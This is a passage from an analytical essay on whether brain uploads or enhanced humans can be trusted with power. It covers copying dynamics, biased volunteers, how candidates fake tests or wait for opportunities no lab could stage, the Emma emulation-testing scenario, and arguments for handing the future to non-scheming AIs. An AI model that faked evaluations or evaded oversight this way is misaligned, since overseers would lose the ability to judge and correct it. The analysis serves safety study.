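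That would stop drift, but it would also preserve every fault the doctor had when the laboratory saved her state. If she did too little for people she couldn't see, a hundred million copies would make the same mistake at once, and none would live long enough to meet someone who could talk them out of it. The group could save a new version after learning something, but somebody would have to decide which lessons to keep. Shulman himself says that such a workforce could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent and appalling tyranny.

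Sacrificing oneself for one's copies doesn't show concern for strangers. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would find this unbearable, but a superorganism made of copies could run new ones on the captured hardware and regard the losses as routine. Its members would have been perfectly selfless towards one another while destroying their enemy.

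### Could altruists keep up?

Giving every lineage the same copying quota could stop selfish uploads from taking over, because they would gain nothing from wanting more copies. But if enforcement is imperfect, the quota may only slow them down. Suppose inspectors prevent nine out of ten of the extra copies in the earlier example. The selfish uploads' advantage falls from 10% to 1%, but they still become a majority after 462 rounds. Stopping them altogether requires a penalty that takes away more copies than a lineage gains by cheating.

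Hanson opposed bans on copying because he thought people would copy themselves secretly or move to a country that allowed it. He also thought delaying uploading would make things worse, because computers would be cheaper by the time it began and the first uploads could multiply faster. He preferred to tax copies and compensate the people they displaced. *3. Uploading* proposes instead that all the copies of one person share a single vote. This would keep a selfish person from winning elections by making copies, though their copies could still buy most of the computers.

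Altruists could also compete more effectively than the example assumes by delaying their giving. Suppose a lineage that reinvests all its spare income grows by 10% per round, while the doctor's gives away a tenth of its spare income and grows by 9%. If they start equal, the first will outnumber hers two to one after 76 rounds. But she could also reinvest everything and do more good later with a much larger fortune. This would work if she kept her intention to give for long enough, but children who need bed nets this year would get nothing, and she would always have a reason to wait another round.

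Altruistic uploads might do better by cooperating with one another. Suppose each altruistic lineage spends 10 units per round helping another lineage, which gains 30. If altruists choose whom to help at random, selfish lineages receive just as much help but spend nothing, so they grow faster. If altruists help only one another, each gains a net 20 units and selfish lineages get nothing. To do this, altruists would need a reliable way to recognise one another. Shulman thinks that exhaustive tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software could reveal what an upload is loyal to.

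But this only protects altruism towards other altruistic uploads. An ordinary patient can't offer much in return, so a lineage that helps patients still falls behind one that helps only its allies. Altruists would have to agree to share the work of caring for outsiders and exclude anyone who didn't do their part.

Shulman suggests that superorganisms could enforce agreements like this. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could go anywhere. To keep them from carrying secrets home, the teams could send only short public messages and would regularly return to their saved state. If enough groups joined, they could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to make and enforce decisions for the whole world. That would end the kind of competition that rewards selfishness. It would also remove every rival who might restrain the people in charge, so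 it would be worth doing only if those people had good motives.

Ordinary people's safety depends on such arrangements too. Hanson argued that uploads needn't rob anyone, and compared a revolt by uploads to short people deciding one night to kill all the tall ones. Short people don't do this, because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be next. He advised letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* doubts that his later picture, in which some ordinary humans live off their investments in upload companies, could last, because uploads that clever should find a way to take the income. The objection seems right about uploads who want to take the income. Short people are as capable as tall people, so Hanson's comparison leaves out the most important difference, the uploads' greater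 ability.

### Who would volunteer?

So far the selfish have been 1% of the population, but the first uploads wouldn't be a random sample. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that if enhancement is risky or controversial, its first users may be reckless, overconfident or contemptuous of rules. Persecution could then make them more hostile to everyone else. The essay offers this only as a possibility, and nobody seems to have surveyed the likely candidates.

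Research on other kinds of volunteers shows that self-selection can matter. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland advertised for students to join "a psychological study of prison life", using wording close to that of the Stanford prison experiment, and ran a second advertisement that left out the words about prison. Students who answered the first scored higher on aggression, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and lower on empathy and altruism, than those who answered the second. The first group seems to have been drawn to a situation that suited them.

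The kind of person a job attracts can depend on what the job offers. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In a similar test in Denmark, where officials are much less corrupt, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that the more honest students wanted to work for the government. Enhancement will probably attract people who want to be rich and unaccountable if it offers that chance, but it may attract people more like the doctor if it means years of tests and a modest research post.

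Some of the first people to be uploaded or augmented, like today's implant patients, might not be seeking power. Hanson thought many early uploads might be people who had been frozen after death in the hope of revival, since researchers might more easily get permission to dissect their brains. These people would have chosen to live longer, but investors and governments would still decide which of them to copy.

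Self-selection and copying would reinforce each other. Suppose 1% of people would abuse great power, and they are twenty times as likely as other people to volunteer. They would then make up about 17% of the volunteers. If they also multiplied 10% faster in each round of copying, they would be a majority after 17 rounds, compared with 49 if they had started at 1%.

The first group could keep its influence even without such an advantage. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, because they would have more experience than later arrivals and employers would already know how well they worked. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the concern that a large early cohort of enhanced people would form a close community, share the same mistakes and stop noticing one another's faults. The public might trust them too much because they all agreed. Shulman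 concludes that we should try to shape the character of the first uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. If the doctor were one of them, a large part of the world's population might share both the doctor's dedication to dying patients and the doctor's short temper with administrators.

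## How could anyone tell whether an enhanced person can be trusted with power?

Suppose a committee has to decide whether to upload the doctor first. It can read her personnel file, talk to her friends, give her tests and watch what she does after every step. But most of what it learns will come from a time when she had little power and other people could stop her.

### What a good record is worth

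The doctor has thirty years of good conduct behind her. A colleague who would abuse great power could have nearly the same record, because hospitals promote doctors who treat patients well and sack those who don't. Suppose 90% of candidates wouldn't abuse great power. If 98% of them have a spotless record, and so do 90% of the rest, the doctor's spotless record raises the committee's confidence in her only from 90% to 91%.

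Good conduct is much stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the person would have gained by behaving badly. A comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* therefore suggests looking for people who have kept promises that were hard to keep, without expecting a reward. Suppose the doctor promised a dying man that she would look after his disabled brother, and has visited the brother every Sunday for eleven years. If 30% of trustworthy candidates had done something comparable, but only 5% of the others, the visits would raise the committee's confidence in her from 90% to 98%. I made up these percentages, but the visits would be good evidence as long as untrustworthy people rarely do such things.

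Evidence of this kind is scarce because people rarely record promises that nobody checks. It will also become less reliable once committees start looking for it, since ambitious people will start keeping such promises in order to be chosen. A promise the doctor made long before anyone thought of uploading her is therefore better evidence than one she made last year. The essayist agrees with the commenter about promises but admits to having no principled way to select for them. The only person the essayist can name who seems to have shown this sort of commitment is Yudkowsky, who in 1999 didn't trust even himself.

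The committee can also look at how she has used the little power she has had. Patients with no family can't help her career, and nobody would complain on their behalf if she went home on time, so her evenings with them are better evidence than her good manners towards the hospital's donors. Still, being kind on a ward doesn't show how she would run a city, since power affected even the honest leaders in Bendahan's experiments.

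### Asking the people who know her

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people with long careers spent helping others, good introspection, physical signs of empathy such as small facial movements, and positive interviews with close friends and relatives. Friends can know things about a candidate that she doesn't. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire found that friends judged students' intelligence and creativity better than the students themselves did, while the students were better judges of their own anxiety. People seem to be bad at judging themselves on traits they very much want to have, which for most people probably include kindness.

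But candidates choose their friends, and friends tend to judge generously. The committee might learn more from junior nurses, former tenants and the administrators she loses her temper with. Her ex-husband might be unfair, but he would know how she behaves when she isn't getting her way.

The committee will learn less from interviews as she becomes more capable. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the worry that society will be worse at noticing when extremely intelligent people are lying, mistaken or overconfident, because it has no experience of anyone like them. People are poor at detecting lies even when ordinary people tell them. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

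### Choosing the first candidate

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process based partly on how governments choose judges and astronauts. Candidates must be volunteers aged 21 to 65. The process excludes people with a serious brain injury, certain mental disorders or a conviction for violent crime. It also excludes the researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. It favours friendly, charitable people who are satisfied with their lives, care about everyone's welfare and don't much want power.

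The researchers would advertise worldwide, then give applicants personality tests that are deliberately long and tedious, so that anyone who isn't very interested drops out. The remaining applicants would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

The doctor would do well in this process. Living with the applicants is probably its best feature, because it is hard to keep up an act every day for a year. But the applicants would know what they were competing for, and tedious tests favour whoever most wants to be uploaded, including people who want it for bad reasons. Feygin and colleagues also prefer passive candidates who avoid conflict. Such people might be less likely to seize power, but also less likely to refuse when an investor or a general asks them to do something terrible.

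The process only measures people before they are uploaded. Feygin and colleagues themselves think an upload who can't die is highly likely to turn against its creators at some point. They would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes wrong.

A committee may not be able to choose so carefully. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population. But a laboratory might produce useful emulations before it can produce ones with these traits, which is why the question in his title matters.

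### What a pass is worth

Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are trustworthy, and 99% of them pass a certain test. So do 60% of the others, because they can work out which answers the examiners want. Then 891 trustworthy candidates and 60 untrustworthy ones pass, so passing raises the probability that a candidate is trustworthy only from 90% to 94%. Failing is more informative, since 40 of the 49 candidates who fail are untrustworthy.

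How much a pass is worth depends mainly on how many untrustworthy people can fake it:

| Untrustworthy candidates who pass | Trustworthy share of those who pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 98% |
| 60% | 94% |
| 99% | 90% |

Repeating the test helps only if different untrustworthy people pass each time. In that case, ten passes in a row would raise the committee's confidence to 99.9%. But someone who can fake one test can probably fake the next. If the same 60 untrustworthy people pass all ten, confidence ends up at 93%, slightly lower than after a single test, because each round fails a few more trustworthy people by chance.

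Ordinary people can already fake personality tests to some extent. In 1999 Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones combined studies in which researchers told participants to make a good impression, and found that the participants could typically raise their scores by half a standard deviation or more. By step ninety, an untrustworthy doctor could work out what almost any test was for. She would then belong in the last row of the table, where the committee learns nothing from a pass.

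This is a good reason to test an enhanced person after every small enhancement, starting while she is still bad at deceiving people. If she loses some of her concern for others at the thirtieth enhancement, examiners who are nearly as capable as she is have a fair chance of noticing, provided they haven't changed in the same way. A laboratory that first tested her after the ninetieth might never detect the loss, because she could by then be much better at hiding it.

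The tests should also require the enhanced person to act, because anyone can say she would share her electricity with a hospital. To learn more, examiners have to offer her something she really wants and make her believe nobody will know if she takes it.

### Testing copies

The laboratory could test an uploaded doctor in ways impossible with anyone else. Suppose it starts forty copies of her from the same saved state, gives twenty of them the next enhancement, and lets all forty live through the same year. The unaltered copies show how much a year of experience changes her, so any clear difference in the enhanced group is probably due to the enhancement. The laboratory then gives every copy a chance to take electricity from a hospital when no one seems to be watching. If two of the unaltered copies and nine of the enhanced ones take it, the engineers should stop enhancing her.

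Every test can also use a fresh copy of her that doesn't remember earlier tests, so she can't learn from practice what the examiners want. But she knew before her scan that the laboratory would test her, and a convenient chance to steal in private looks like a test. An untrustworthy doctor could wait for an opportunity too large for a laboratory to have staged.

The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who wanted earlier versions of an upload to monitor later ones also suggests a voting system. The commenter advises an upload who plans to make copies and share power with them to think first about the problems of democracies.

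Voting among versions also has a problem, because altered versions can come to outnumber the earlier ones. Suppose each version of the doctor gets one vote, starting with the one at step zero. The engineers reduced the doctor's distress at step forty, so the versions with less distress would hold a majority from step eighty onwards. By step one hundred, they could outvote the earlier ones by 61 to 40.

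*Superintelligence 22*, which summarises part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an arrangement that depends less on numbers. Emulations are ranked by intelligence, and each level polices the one directly above it, using equipment that gives the less intelligent side an advantage. This seems better than asking the doctor at step zero to supervise the doctor at step one hundred. But a fault at a low level could pass all the way up, because each supervisor would see it as normal.

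### Emma

The most informative tests would also treat the doctor badly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma and wants to be sure of her before it sells her services. The company combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so Emma is not an upload of one person, and adjusts the result until she can think coherently. Engineers then repeatedly trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, where she seems to have chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also check whether her values survive betrayal and bereavement. One stage takes less than two years, but Emma experiences it as about ten million.

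Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, such as deceiving her, monitoring her thoughts and destroying copies of her. They argue that it is hard to remove these wrongs without losing safety. If the company told Emma which worlds were fake, for example, it would learn very little from what she did in them. They don't claim that emulations will typically be treated as Emma is, or that nobody could test one ethically. When every company justifies such treatment by saying that slowing down would let a less scrupulous rival win the race, together they create that race.

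Emma can't consent to the process that creates her, but the doctor can because she exists before the scan. She might agree to years of deception for her patients' sake. But a copy who remembers signing the consent form will suspect that every temptation is a test. If the laboratory erases that memory, a copy grieving for a daughter who isn't dead won't know that she agreed to be deceived. Bradley and Saad also point out that a mind may change so much during the process that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent at the next.

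Emma's treatment also weakens the evidence it is supposed to produce. Her engineers keep changing her until she passes, so the final version may care about people or may just be better at recognising tests. A later pass by the doctor would be stronger evidence if her laboratory stopped to investigate each failure instead of continuing to adjust her. For extra safety, the company makes Emma averse to reflecting on her own values. Doing that to the doctor would take away the self-awareness that was one of the main reasons for trusting her.

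Bradley and Saad discuss another safeguard: leaving Emma unsure, even after her release, whether the tests are over. This might make an untrustworthy doctor behave well for years, but she would be doing so out of fear, so her behavior would be little evidence of what she would do once she was sure that nobody was testing her.

### Would an AI be easier to check?

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, argued in 2025 that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He was writing about a plan to create huge numbers of highly intelligent people by selecting and editing embryos. He says an AI's engineers know how they trained it and can read much of its reasoning as it works. They can also pause it, restore an earlier version, edit it, and make as many copies as they like of the version that behaves best.

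We can't do any of this with people. Their minds are opaque and no two are the same, so someone would have to check each one. To find out which genes make people kind, researchers would have to wait about twenty years for each generation of children to grow up. Millidge also thinks we already know that humans want power and status, that clever psychopaths can hide what they are, and that power tends to corrupt. He asks what we would do if a tenth of these children turned out to be brilliant psychopaths, and he thinks all the answers he can come up with are dystopian.

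Most of his practical points don't hold for uploads. A laboratory can pause the doctor, restore her, copy her, and record everything in her emulated brain without her noticing. It can try out an enhancement in weeks. His point about opaque minds still partly holds, because engineers who can't interpret the recordings might have a complete record of what her brain did at a patient's bedside and still not know whether she was sympathetic or pretending to be.

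AI may also be harder to check than Millidge suggests. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling humans. This is compatible with his point that engineers can look inside an AI much more easily than inside a person, because people have had thousands of years of practice at dealing with one another. *Why would making humans smarter help?* adds that even the most intelligent humans have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, whereas an AI's designers have to find a way to instil them.

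Millidge argues that the values we most admire, such as selflessness, are largely cultural, are passed on through language, and often conflict with our natural drives. He concludes that being human gives no one special access to good values, and that an AI trained on human writing can learn them too. He is probably right that an AI can learn what these values are, but ethics professors know a great deal about morality and behave much like other professors, so knowing what kindness requires is not enough to make a human or an AI kind. If Millidge is right about culture, the doctor's friends also have a new reason to worry, because at a thousand times normal speed she would spend centuries almost cut off from the culture that taught her to be kind.

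Some people would rather trust an AI because it might have a better character than any human. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that designers can aim to make an AI virtuous, whereas evolution didn't aim for virtue in humans. The blogger would first want strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming, such as consistently friendly behavior in important situations where it could have misbehaved. The blogger would also want it to have stable preferences and a good record in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and would have people consult it on major decisions for a while before letting it make them.

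The doctor should have to meet all of these conditions too, even though she is human. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants an AI whose values change in response to good arguments, while the doctor's friends mostly hope that her values won't change much.

### The case for slow, scattered enhancement

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* lists many advantages of the human route in reply to Millidge, who had said its only advantage was that it would happen later. It assumes that values depend fairly smoothly on how a mind is built, so a slightly modified human should have slightly modified values. Progress would be slow enough for governments and ordinary people to think about each step. Enhanced children would grow up in many families, schools and countries, and no single laboratory would control them.

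Enhanced people would also need the same things as everyone else. They would breathe the same air, so they would have a reason not to poison it. A law that stops swindlers from cheating an enhanced child's parents out of their home would also protect the Amish. Because enhanced people would still be expensive to raise and feed, ordinary people could probably go on earning a living for a long time.

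Responding to Millidge's question about psychopaths, a reader commenting on the reply thinks that if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, the other 99% could deal with them. The reader would even be comfortable handing over the future to about ten healthier and far more intelligent clones of themselves, as long as each had different genetic edits so that no single editing mistake would affect all ten.

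The points about children are good, but I am less sure about the assumption that values change smoothly, since brain injuries a centimetre or two apart can have opposite effects on people's willingness to help. The reply also describes a scenario in which enhanced humans kill everyone else. According to the reply, this would be very bad, but the future would still be a human one, which is pretty important.

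Most of the reply's advantages disappear if the enhanced person is an upload. The doctor doesn't need clean air or food, she can change quickly, and anyone with enough computers can copy her cheaply. A single laboratory has her on its machines, and a million copies would all have grown up in the same family. Her defenders can answer many of Millidge's objections by pointing out that she is software, but then they can't also rely on the safeguards that come with having a body and a childhood.

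### Limiting what she can do

The committee could worry less about judging the doctor correctly if it didn't have to give her so much power. *Why would making humans smarter help?* grants that a power grab by enhanced people is a reasonable fear, but says the problem is manageable if they start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

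Sharing power among several people can make up for a lot of uncertainty about each of them. Suppose three enhanced people from different backgrounds have all passed the test that leaves a 6% chance of each being untrustworthy. If every major decision needs all three to agree, they can do something terrible on purpose only if all three are untrustworthy. The chance of that is about 1 in 4,000, as long as one being untrustworthy doesn't make the others more likely to be. If two votes out of three are enough, the chance is about 1%. With three copies of the doctor, the chance stays at about 6%, because they would probably all be trustworthy or all not.

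Requiring everyone to agree would let one untrustworthy person block a vaccine until the others gave in, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the three is untrustworthy. Even three trustworthy people would need time to review one another's plans, and during an epidemic the delay could kill people.

Dividing power works less well when one person is far more capable than everyone else. Courts, newspapers, auditors and voters usually protect us partly because they make different mistakes. If the doctor can persuade any judge, she can probably persuade any editor or auditor too, and then all the checks fail together. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also raises the concern that society might be unable to punish extremely intelligent people who behaved badly. So it matters a great deal that several unrelated people reach her level at about the same time, or that she waits for them.

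Some limits on an enhanced person's power work even if nobody can follow her reasoning. A city could give her authority over its hospitals for two years at a time and require her to predict in writing what each policy will do. Anyone could then compare the number of patients who died with her forecast. This would show whether she was competent and whether she had been honest about measurable results. It wouldn't reveal a plan that takes fifty years, and it only protects people if they can still take the hospitals back.

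The committee should also ask her whether she accepts these limits, while it can still act on a refusal. It would learn very little from her agreement, because an untrustworthy doctor might also agree if she expected to outgrow the limits. It would learn much more from a refusal, because a trustworthy doctor would probably agree, knowing how little anyone can prove about her.
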